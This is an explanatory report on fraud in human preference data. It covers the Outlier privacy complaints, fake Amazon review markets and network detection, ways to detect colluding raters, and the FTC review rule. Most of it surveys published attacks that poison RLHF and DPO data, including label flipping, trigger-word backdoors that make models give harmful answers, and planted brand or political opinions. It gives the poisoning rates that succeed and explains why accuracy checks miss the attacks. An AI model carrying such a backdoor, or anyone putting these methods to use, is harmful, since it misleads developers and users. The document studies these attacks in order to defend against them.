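On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that Outlier tracks workers with advertising and analytics tools, subjects them to repeated biometric identity checks and ignores requests for copies of their data. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) adds that, in the French complaint, noyb alleges that one tool logs cursor activity and keyboard input. The Dutch complaint lists connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn and Google, among others.

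Scale calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it needs such tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also says workers choose whether to turn on a separate program that records their screens on some projects. As of late October, no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

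Identity checks have an obvious purpose when people are selling accounts, but it's harder to see how advertising trackers would help. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why "LinkedIn or Facebook" should know which tasks someone is working on, and Scale's general statement about fraud doesn't really explain this.

Low pay is a common complaint too. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a study that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them. AFP (2025) reported on research that found data workers mostly live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. In a reply quoted by Tech Policy Press, Scale defended this kind of work as a flexible way to earn money for people who choose when and how much they work.

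Both descriptions can be accurate. The Spinoff's writer earned more than $40 an hour for onboarding, while a contractor who gets reduced pay for overtime may do part of a difficult task for almost nothing. Higher pay would give raters more reason to keep the job, but the Gujarat auditors who earned higher fees at some factories still misreported at others, so a raise without better checks might not lead to more honest labels.

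Contractors could also help laboratories find bad data if they felt safe reporting it. The American trade union CWA says restrictive non-disclosure agreements make it hard for data workers to speak up. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, cites media reports that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, fired workers on the Gemini project after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. A rater who has seen that happen may hesitate to report that the guidelines make no sense or that half the team is using ChatGPT.

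## Organised fake reviews on Amazon and how networks expose them

Trade in rating accounts happens mostly in private, so nobody knows how large it is. The market for fake Amazon reviews is easier to observe because sellers recruit reviewers in Facebook groups that anyone can find by searching for "Amazon Review". For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into these groups to record which products sellers were buying reviews for, then followed the same products on Amazon. The researchers could watch sellers ask for fake reviews, whereas the studies of hotels and restaurants had to infer cheating from patterns in the ratings.

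### A refund for five stars

On an average day between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 Facebook groups, each with roughly 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Adding up the groups' figures would overstate the trade, since the same people often belonged to several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon reappeared.

A typical seller posted a photo of the product with words like "need reviews" and arranged the rest by private message. To avoid alerting Amazon, the seller gave the reviewer search terms instead of a link. The reviewer found the product, paid the full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, ideally a long one with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

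Amazon labels these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product. The hotel study's method, which compared a site that requires a purchase with one that doesn't, therefore wouldn't expose them. Sellers also wanted reviewers with an American account and past reviews, so that the accounts wouldn't look new.

The researchers saw sellers buy only positive reviews. To buy negative reviews of a competitor's product, a seller would have to pay the product's full price, and any customers the competitor lost might go to another seller.

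The main cost of a fake review is the product itself. Suppose *P* is the price, λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ is the sales tax rate, *F* is PayPal's fee and *c* is Amazon's commission. If the reviewer gets only a refund, one review costs the seller *P*(1 − λ + τ + *F* + *c*), and each extra genuine sale earns *P*(λ − *c*). The number of extra sales needed to break even is

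$$Q = \frac{1 - \lambda + \tau + F + c}{\lambda - c}$$

The researchers used a tax rate of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and an Amazon commission of 8%. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, one review costs the seller $19.37 and each extra sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 sales. At the same price, fake reviews are a better investment for sellers whose products cost less to make. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, which would make fake reviews less attractive.

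### What the reviews bought

Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants recorded roughly 1,500 products, choosing posts without regard to the type of product. The researchers treated the first and last posts about a product as the start and end of its campaign. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

Most of the products weren't new and already had good ratings when sellers began recruiting reviewers for them. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for products in the same search results. Earlier campaigns that the researchers didn't see may have raised some of those ratings. Almost none of the products came from well-known brands, which fits the evidence that hotel and restaurant chains cheat less.

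After a campaign began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, but the increase disappeared within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and this increase lasted longer. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

Fake reviews may not have caused all of that increase, because many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers at around that time, so they had tried to buy reviews but gained little from it. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had started recruiting earlier or later.

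Amazon ranks products by sales, with the best seller at number one. After recruiting began, the unlucky products' rank numbers rose by about 22%, meaning their sales got worse, while the other products' rank numbers fell by about 16%. The estimated difference is −0.375 on a logarithmic scale. Successful campaigns therefore made the rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been ($1 - e^{-0.375}$), enough to move a product from 26,200th place to about 18,000th. The paper reports a 45.5% reduction, but that figure is how much higher the unlucky products' rank numbers were relative to the others ($e^{0.375} - 1$).

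The two groups didn't differ noticeably in how they changed their prices, coupons or advertising. When the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the effect disappeared. These checks make the result fairly convincing, although 74 products is a small group. The analysis removes weekly changes that affected every product, but it can't fully rule out that the start of the pandemic in March 2020 hurt the unlucky products more than the others.

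### When the buying stopped

Sales fell after the campaigns ended. Average ratings in new reviews fell below their level at the start of recruiting, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for fewer than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaign.

This is evidence against the view that fake reviews help shoppers tell good products from bad ones. They could help if sellers of good products bought most of them. In a 2006 model that the researchers cite, Dellarocas showed that this would happen if each improvement in a rating raised demand by more than the one before. But the ratings of new products fell especially sharply once genuine customers arrived, when they should have stayed high if good sellers had been doing most of the buying.

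A one-star rating is an imprecise measure of quality because some customers may give one to pull down an average they think is too high. But the wording of the complaints also points to poor products. One-star reviews after a campaign tended to contain phrases such as "waste money" and "stop work", while earlier ones more often concerned particular features. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, Hollenbeck advises shoppers to read the most recent reviews, because complaints tend to follow a burst of fake praise.

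Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products. The deleted reviews were longer than the rest and had more photos, so Amazon evidently wasn't fooled by the features sellers had asked for. But it took an average of more than 100 days to delete a review, with a median of 53 days, and by then most campaigns had ended. The products kept their improved search rankings even after Amazon had removed many of the reviews that helped them get there.

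For preference data, the delay matters because deleting a poisoned label doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model or correct it in some other way.

### Looking at who reviewed what

Researchers have often trained fake-review detectors on fakes they commissioned themselves, like the hotel reviews bought for a dollar each, or on reviews that a platform had already filtered out. Commissioned fakes may not resemble the ones that sellers buy, and a detector trained on filtered reviews can't learn to find the ones that the filter misses. Paid reviewers also have a reason to adapt, and if a detector flags a certain phrase or a sudden burst of reviews, they can change their wording or wait a few days.

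He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, looked for products that bought reviews instead of trying to judge each review. They used the products found on Facebook and drew a network in which two products are linked if they have a reviewer in common. They then calculated four numbers for each product:

- Its degree is the total number of reviewers it shares with other products.
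- Its clustering coefficient is the share of its neighbours that are also linked to one another. If a product has four neighbours, they form six pairs, and if five of those pairs share reviewers, the coefficient is 5/6.
- Its eigenvector centrality is high when it shares reviewers with products that themselves share many reviewers with others.
- Its PageRank is a similar score that gives a neighbour less weight if it has many neighbours of its own.

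The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with metadata, such as the timing of reviews and the share with five stars, and with words and images. In the table, AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen product whose seller bought reviews than to a randomly chosen comparison product. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

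| Information used | AUC | Buyers correctly flagged | Other products correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Clustering and eigenvector centrality only | 0.879 | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 88.1% |

Metadata did nearly as well as the network, so the main argument for using the network is that it is hard to disguise. A seller can ask reviewers for a different writing style for free, but must find more willing reviewers to avoid sharing them with other sellers. This argument is plausible, though the study didn't test what sellers would do if they knew Amazon was using the method.

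The network classifier also wrongly flagged 16% of the comparison products, compared with 7% for the text classifier. That would be a serious problem if few products had paid reviews. If 200 of 10,000 products did, the classifier would catch about 159 of them and wrongly flag about 1,578 others, so only one in 11 flagged products would have paid reviews. Amazon could require stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more products with paid reviews. Some of the comparison products may also have had paid reviews arranged elsewhere, which would make the true error rate lower.

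A platform may not have a list of known buyers to learn from, so the researchers used a program to sort all 65,000 products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category into 20 clusters. Two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test provided, because the researchers identified the suspects with their own classifier, which used some of the same network features used to form the clusters.

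Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) have since applied a related method to public data. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* reports that the method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products they had also seen in Facebook groups. They estimate that nearly 20% of the five-star reviews in a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023 sit within a structure typical of recruitment. These reviews are not necessarily all fake, because an honest review can also end up in such a structure.

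### Ten reviewers in common

Simple arithmetic explains why paid reviewers leave such a strong trace. Suppose 1,000 people sell reviews, and they supply 100 reviews to each of 200 products. If the reviewers for each product are a random selection from the pool, the expected number that two of these products share is

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{1{,}000} = 10$$

If two products with no fake reviews each had 100 reviewers drawn at random from a million customers, they would share 0.01 reviewers on average. Even one shared reviewer would be unusual, and ten would be extremely unlikely.

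Adding genuine reviews doesn't hide the overlap, because any two of the 200 products would still share about ten paid reviewers even if each product also had 900 honest ones. The sellers would need a pool of 10,000 paid reviewers to reduce the overlap to one, and a million to make it as small as the overlap between honest products.

Two products can share reviewers even when all their reviews are genuine. Someone who buys a tent is more likely to buy a sleeping bag, and very popular products will share some customers by chance. If two products each had 10,000 reviewers drawn at random from a million, they would share about 100. A detector therefore has to compare the overlap with the amount expected for products of that kind and popularity.

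The timing of reviews can help expose organised fake reviewers. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes research by Li and colleagues, who found that groups of fake reviewers tend to review the same set of products within a short period. Twelve people reviewing the same tent, toaster and dog bed in one week is much more suspicious than a shared history of buying camping equipment over several years.

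### When the platform chooses the items

These methods don't work on contractors who rate whatever a platform sends them. If two contractors judged the same 200 answers on the same afternoon, the platform probably gave them the same batch, so their shared items and matching times don't prove collusion.

Their mistakes are more informative. Suppose two raters answer the same 200 gold questions, each with two possible answers, and each rater gets 80% right. If they work independently, they should both be wrong on about

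$$200 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 8$$

questions. If the second rater copied the first, they would share all 40 of the first rater's mistakes. The standard deviation for independent raters is about 2.8, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Even someone who copied only half of the answers would share about 24 mistakes.

Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence of collusion than shared wrong answers, because honest raters who answer correctly will agree anyway. Two independent raters who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of questions. A check that looked only for high agreement would therefore tend to flag the best raters.

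Hard questions make honest raters err together too. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions are so confusing that raters get only 40% of them right, while they get 90% of the other 160 right. Each rater still scores 80% overall, but two independent raters would now share about 16 mistakes instead of eight:

$$40 \times 0.6^2 + 160 \times 0.1^2 = 16$$

A developer who ignored this would think the pair was nearly three standard deviations above normal and might dismiss two honest people. Estimating the error rate for each question separately avoids this mistake. If raters get question *i* wrong with probability $q_i$, two independent raters should share about $\sum q_i^2$ mistakes. A copyist with 40 shared mistakes would still stand out against an expected 16. But if every rater got the same 40 questions wrong and the other 160 right, the developer could not distinguish copying from honest work.

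To estimate those error rates, the developer needs many raters to answer each gold question. Ordinary preference data has too little overlap between raters. If each of 1,000 raters judges 200 random response pairs, and only two people judge each one, any two raters will have an average of just 0.2 response pairs in common. The developer also has to allow for the number of rater pairs being tested. A pool of 1,000 raters contains almost 500,000 rater pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in a thousand would wrongly flag about 500.

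Colluding raters can also get past gold questions by sharing the correct answers and lying only on the subject they care about. To detect this, the developer could give several raters the same ordinary comparisons and look for unusual choices that they share. If honest raters split 90–10 on each of 200 comparisons, two independent raters would both choose the unpopular answer about twice, while a copyist would share all 20 or so of the other rater's unpopular choices.

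Even so, two people who both dislike long answers could share many unpopular choices without having met. This method detects raters whose judgments aren't independent. They may be colluding, using the same chatbot or have similar taste, so a match justifies an investigation but isn't enough evidence to fire someone.

Comparing accounts would also help detect fake ones on an open site such as Arena, where an attacker can evade tests of individual voters by casting only a few votes from each account. If 100 accounts cast three votes each, analysing them as a group provides 300 votes. However, it is difficult to group the accounts without assuming in advance which ones belong together.

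### Reviews written by AI

The Amazon sellers recruited their reviewers before ChatGPT existed. The reviewers often hadn't opened the product, so they had to invent the details. A chatbot can now invent them in seconds, in good English and in a different style for every account. That makes wording a worse clue than it was in 2020, when a classifier that used text already missed 44% of the products whose sellers bought reviews.

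Detecting AI writing wouldn't solve the problem, because honest customers also use chatbots to edit their reviews, and paid reviewers can write without them.

Network evidence should hold up better because it doesn't depend on how the reviews are worded. A seller who wants a "Verified Purchase" label still needs an account that has bought the product, and an account with a believable history is harder to produce than a positive review. Automation might make it cheaper to run many such accounts, though, and with a larger pool of accounts, products would have fewer reviewers in common. Overgoor and colleagues analysed reviews from 2023, which can't show how far this had gone by 2025 or 2026.

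### The American rule against fake reviews

In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a rule aimed specifically at deceptive reviews. It took effect that October. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), it bans:

- creating, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience or existence, including AI-generated ones
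- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection
- company-controlled review sites that pose as independent
- suppressing negative reviews, for example with groundless legal threats
- buying or selling fake followers and views on social media

Each violation can cost up to $53,088. The second ban covers the trade on Facebook almost exactly. A template for the FTC's warning letters, described in Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*, mentions refunds and free products offered in exchange for a favourable review.

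Enforcement started slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls this the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes one earlier use, in a case against Growth Cave, a company that had allegedly published testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it.

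Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026 under the rule and other laws. They allege that the company posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians, and they are seeking civil penalties.

The FTC can also challenge dishonest reviews without relying on the new rule, under its older, general power over deceptive practices. In October 2026, it persuaded a court to temporarily halt the activities of Digital Forensics Corporation, which it accuses of deceptive review practices and of defrauding sextortion victims, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $100 million over allegations that included misleading customers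 about reviews, shipping times and the origin of its cotton. The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*.

### Does the rule cover preference data?

The rule probably doesn't cover most preference data, because reviews inform other customers about a product, while a contractor's preference labels go to a developer and the public usually never sees them. Many labels are just a click, but the lack of text alone wouldn't exempt them, since the rule treats a star rating without any words as a review. A contractor who invents labels may be breaking an agreement with the vendor, which is different from deceiving shoppers.

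Arena is a harder case because its votes produce a public ranking. A company that paid people to vote for its model would be acting much like an Amazon seller who pays for good reviews. But Arena voters choose between answers from two unnamed models and don't publish an opinion about a product. It's unclear whether such a vote would count as a consumer review, and none of the cases brought so far settles the question.

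If the company then advertised its rank, the FTC might have a better argument under its general power over deceptive practices, since the advertisement would mislead customers even if the votes weren't reviews. That argument wouldn't cover someone who rigged the ranking to win a bet or falsified private labels to change what a chatbot says. Regulators could write a rule for those cases, as they did for fake followers, but it would have to name votes and training data.

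## How few false labels change a reward model

The fewer false labels an attacker needs, the more harm each one can do. Since 2023, researchers have tested how many it takes by falsifying labels in public preference datasets and training models on the result. In some experiments, falsifying fewer than 1% of the labels was enough to control a reward model's verdict. In another, the researcher had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of them to halve the strength of the signal. Both results are believable because the researchers in the first experiments chose which labels to falsify, while the researcher in the other picked them at random.

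### Flipping labels that are already there

The simplest attack swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some records without changing the text. Junlin Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, did this to a dataset of about 30,000 pairs of answers, labelled by which answer was less harmful. Their reward model was based on LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They tried to raise the score of one target answer. To make this as hard as possible, they chose the answer that a reward model trained on the original labels scored lowest.

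The measure was how many other answers the target outscored. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, made the worst answer in the dataset outscore all the others. Pushing the best answer to the bottom took the same number of flips.

They then used poisoned reward models for RLHF, this time with a target answer chosen at random. Without an attack, the finished language model gave that answer to its prompt less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised this to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

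This was easy because the dataset has a limited set of prompts and answers. The same answer appears in many comparisons, and the attacker can reverse the ones that the target lost. The method worked less well elsewhere. Flipping 1% of labels gave a success rate of 60–70% on preferences derived from Amazon product ratings, and flipping 10% gave just over 50% for two of three simulated robots. The researchers also ran the language-model experiment only once, because of the cost, so 0.3% is better treated as a possible result for a repetitive dataset than as a typical one.

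In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, tried to change a model's style by making its answers longer. Longer answers cost customers more when an AI company charges by length. The team flipped 5% of the labels in a larger version of the same dataset, choosing pairs whose answers differed a lot in length but little in safety. After RLHF, LLaMA-7B wrote a longer answer than the honestly trained model for 73.1% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86. When they instead chose at random from the pairs where the longer answer had lost, the figures were 57.1% and 74 tokens.

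As a side effect, the attack raised the finished model's share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, though the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The random version raised that share to 13.7%.

### Hidden triggers and planted opinions

Some raters write the prompts as well as judging the answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious rater who did both, using about 42,500 of Anthropic's records on harmlessness and Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The rater adds a secret word, called a trigger, to some prompts and labels the more harmful answer to each as the better one. If this works, the model behaves well until somebody types the trigger.

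Poisoning 212 records, or 0.5% of the dataset, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it usually gave the harmful answer the higher score. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than the clean model's.

Corrupting the finished language model took about ten times as many records. The trigger survived RLHF only when the attacker had poisoned around 5% of the data. In the last stage of RLHF, the attacker can neither choose nor label the language model's answers, so a poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to write one. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer ran this stage twice or if the attacker stuck to one topic, such as murder. The larger model was no harder to poison than the smaller one.

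Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and doubt that anyone could poison 5% of a real dataset. They also assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and never checks the labels. A developer who uses different prompts or checks the labels should be harder to attack.

In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds new records, including new answers, to make a model praise or criticize a particular target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The researchers had another language model write answers that closely resembled the originals but mentioned the target. They added 3,500 records to a dataset from Reddit (1% of its size) and 2,000 to one from Anthropic (4.6%). The reward model was a version of Google's FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters, and the language model was a version with 11 billion.

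On the Anthropic data, a clean reward model scored the planted answers above the original winners 22% of the time on average, while a poisoned one did so 88% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8%.

The researchers then had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the highest-scoring one. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of the top answers carried the planted opinion and the share was rising. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attempts had succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In many of the attempts to plant praise, almost every answer praised the target, even when the question was unrelated, so anyone who used the model would notice right away.

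### Newer models and DPO

Those models are old now, and later studies have tried similar attacks on others, mostly with DPO. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of the records in Anthropic's dataset to make a model mention a particular name whenever a question ended with "What do you think?" The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often some of the models mentioned each name.

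| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-1.5, 14 billion | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |

Larger models were not consistently harder to poison. The larger Llama-2 model was much harder to poison than the smaller one, but the largest Qwen models were among the easiest. The same attack worked on nearly every question with one model and hardly at all with another, so a poisoning rate measured on one model is a poor predictor of the rate on another. Without the trigger, the poisoned models usually mentioned the names about as often as clean models did.

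Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same Anthropic records and the same kind of trigger as Rando and Tramèr, but trained with DPO. When they chose records at random, they needed to poison 4–5% of the dataset, about the same as for RLHF. When they instead trained a clean model and used it to find the records with the most influence on training, poisoning 0.5% had a similar effect.

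GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 when the attack used 0.5% of records, chosen for their influence, and 3.43 when it used 4%, chosen at random. After two passes, the scores were 2.09 and 2.45, so the smaller attack needs long training. Almost none of Llama 2's influential records were also influential for the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, so an attacker who practises on the wrong model may choose the wrong records.

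Without a trigger, the attack was much weaker. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, had about as much effect as flipping 50% at random.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and no public study appears to have tried this on a leading commercial model.

### Random errors at much higher rates

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's full dataset of 160,800 training pairs. Wu used two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and measured the average lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The lead halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of the labels were false, and for Gemma-2 at 32.6%. With 10% false labels, DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points.

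The Bradley–Terry formula predicts roughly this pattern. If a share *p* of raters prefer the better answer and a fraction *s* of labels are swapped at random, the better answer's new share is

$$p' = p - s(2p - 1)$$

For a pair on which honest raters split 90–10, this gives:

| Labels swapped at random | Share for the better answer | Its fitted lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
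| 19% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better answer's lead halves when about 19% of labels are false, or about 25% for a pair that splits 60–40. But the better answer stays ahead until half of all labels are false, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead.

Smaller leads still do damage. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, picked the answer that a corrupted reward model scored highest for each prompt, and then checked the picks with a clean reward model. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection helped, and with 50% swapped it was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think everything was fine.

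### Why both results hold

Random errors spread across the whole dataset. Swapping 10% of 160,800 labels produces about 16,000 false ones, but correct labels still heavily outnumber them on any given subject.

A targeted attack concentrates a much smaller number of false labels on one target. Suppose an answer appears in 100 comparisons and loses 90 of them. An attacker who flips 80 of those losses gives it 90 wins and 10 losses. In a dataset of 30,000 records, those 80 flips are 0.27% of the labels. If the attacker had flipped 80 labels at random instead, the expected number involving this answer would be about 0.25.

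A result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) supports the same point mathematically. In a simplified form of DPO, flipping a given label changes the push on the model by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model has learned so far. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a push 100 times as strong as one of them, but if they are all at right angles to each other, the total is only ten times as strong and no single subject gets more than one push.

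A secret trigger word concentrates false labels as much as possible, because no honest rater uses the word and the attacker supplies every label on prompts that contain it. That is why 212 records could reverse a reward model's rankings on many kinds of harmful request when the trigger was present. Junlin Wu's team needed only about 90 flips and no trigger, but it was promoting a single answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model more harmful in general is much harder without a trigger.

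Wenbin Wu's study also tested targeted errors. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads reversed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings on new pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest leads. The more damaging errors are also harder for quality control to catch, because reviewers are least likely to question a false label on a close call.

### Raters who don't notice a switched answer

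The same study tested whether people would notice if somebody changed their labels. Fifty workers on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they were asked to explain why. In 91% of these 200 cases, they didn't object.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose a reply that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

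The test made the switch fairly easy to miss, since the page showed only one answer and didn't label it A or B. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switching, so a few may have noticed individual switches without complaining. Still, the result suggests that asking raters to confirm or explain their choices is a weak safeguard. Junlin Wu and her co-authors mention malware that submits false comparisons from a rater's device, and a dishonest employee at a vendor could also alter labels. A rater shown the altered record might defend it.

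AI judges have a different weakness. When Wenbin Wu told them the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs kept out of training and count how often its ranking matches the rater's. If the attacker's subject makes up 0.3% of those pairs, getting all of them wrong lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Rando and Tramèr had about 2,200 test pairs. With accuracy near 74%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a drop of 0.3 points would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

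A trigger doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy if no test prompt contains it. And if the test pairs come from the same raters as the training pairs, some of the test labels will be false too, and a model that has learned to reproduce the false labels will be scored as correct when it matches them.

Honest disagreement makes the effect of false labels harder to notice. In the Prolific study, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. When agreement is that low, developers expect a reward model's choices to differ from many of the labels, so a few extra mistakes don't look strange.

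Wenbin Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after the release. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

A more useful test would report accuracy separately for each sensitive subject, using labels from people the developer has reason to trust. According to Wu's results, statistical tests can also detect a 10% rate of random corruption, but they require the developer to train several models or have a reference known to be clean. A developer with a clean reference for every subject wouldn't need the suspect labels, but a small reference covering a few subjects is practical.

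### What a real rater could do

The experiments give their attackers very different powers.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | How the attacker picks records | Poisoning rate with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junlin Wu and colleagues | Labels | From the whole dataset | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | From the whole dataset | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | At random | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the language model |
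| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds new answers and labels | Creates them | 1–4.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and answers | At random | 3%, for some models |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels | With the help of a clean model | 0.5% |

A contractor, who can't see the rest of the dataset or ask for particular pairs, is much weaker than any of these attackers.

Junlin Wu and her co-authors point out that 70 people labelled the 330,000 pairs in the larger safety dataset, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. That's alarming, but it doesn't mean that four raters could carry out the 0.3% attack, which needed about 90 particular records. If the platform assigned the work at random, four raters would receive about five of those records. The 0.3% figure applies to somebody who can edit the finished dataset, such as a hacker, a vendor's employee or the person who uploads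 a public dataset.

Poisoning rates also understate how many labels a group must supply, because they include only the labels that changed. An attacker who can edit the data has to flip 10 labels in every 100 to turn a 60–40 majority into a tie. The bloc of raters in the earlier example had to supply about 17 in every 100, because some of the people they replaced would have voted the same way as the bloc.

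Raters who write their own prompts can raise a subject, or use a trigger, as often as they like. One rater out of 70 would supply 1.4% of the data, well above the 0.5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Four would supply enough to corrupt the language model too, if nobody checked. An odd word that appears in hundreds of prompts is easy to find once someone looks for it, but an everyday sentence like the one in PoisonBench is not. People who use feedback buttons have the same advantage as these raters because they also choose what they talk about.

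Attackers may not need access to all the data. In Junlin Wu's experiments, success fell fairly slowly when the attacker could see and change only part of it, but the experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, not language models. Published flip rates also aren't necessarily the lowest possible. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method for calculating the fewest flips that lead a reward model to a chosen target, and uses it to reduce the number of flips in existing attacks.

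### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

Theory and experiment seem to point in opposite directions here. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many records an attacker would have to add to make a model behave in a chosen way. For DPO, ignoring rounding and a small tolerance, the number is at least

$$N \ge \frac{c}{0.28} D^2 - n$$

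*n* is the number of honest records, *D* measures how far the target model's parameters are from the starting model's, and *c* is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling that distance quadruples the first term. The researchers compared this minimum with the most that an attack on RLHF could need, and concluded that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the starting model.

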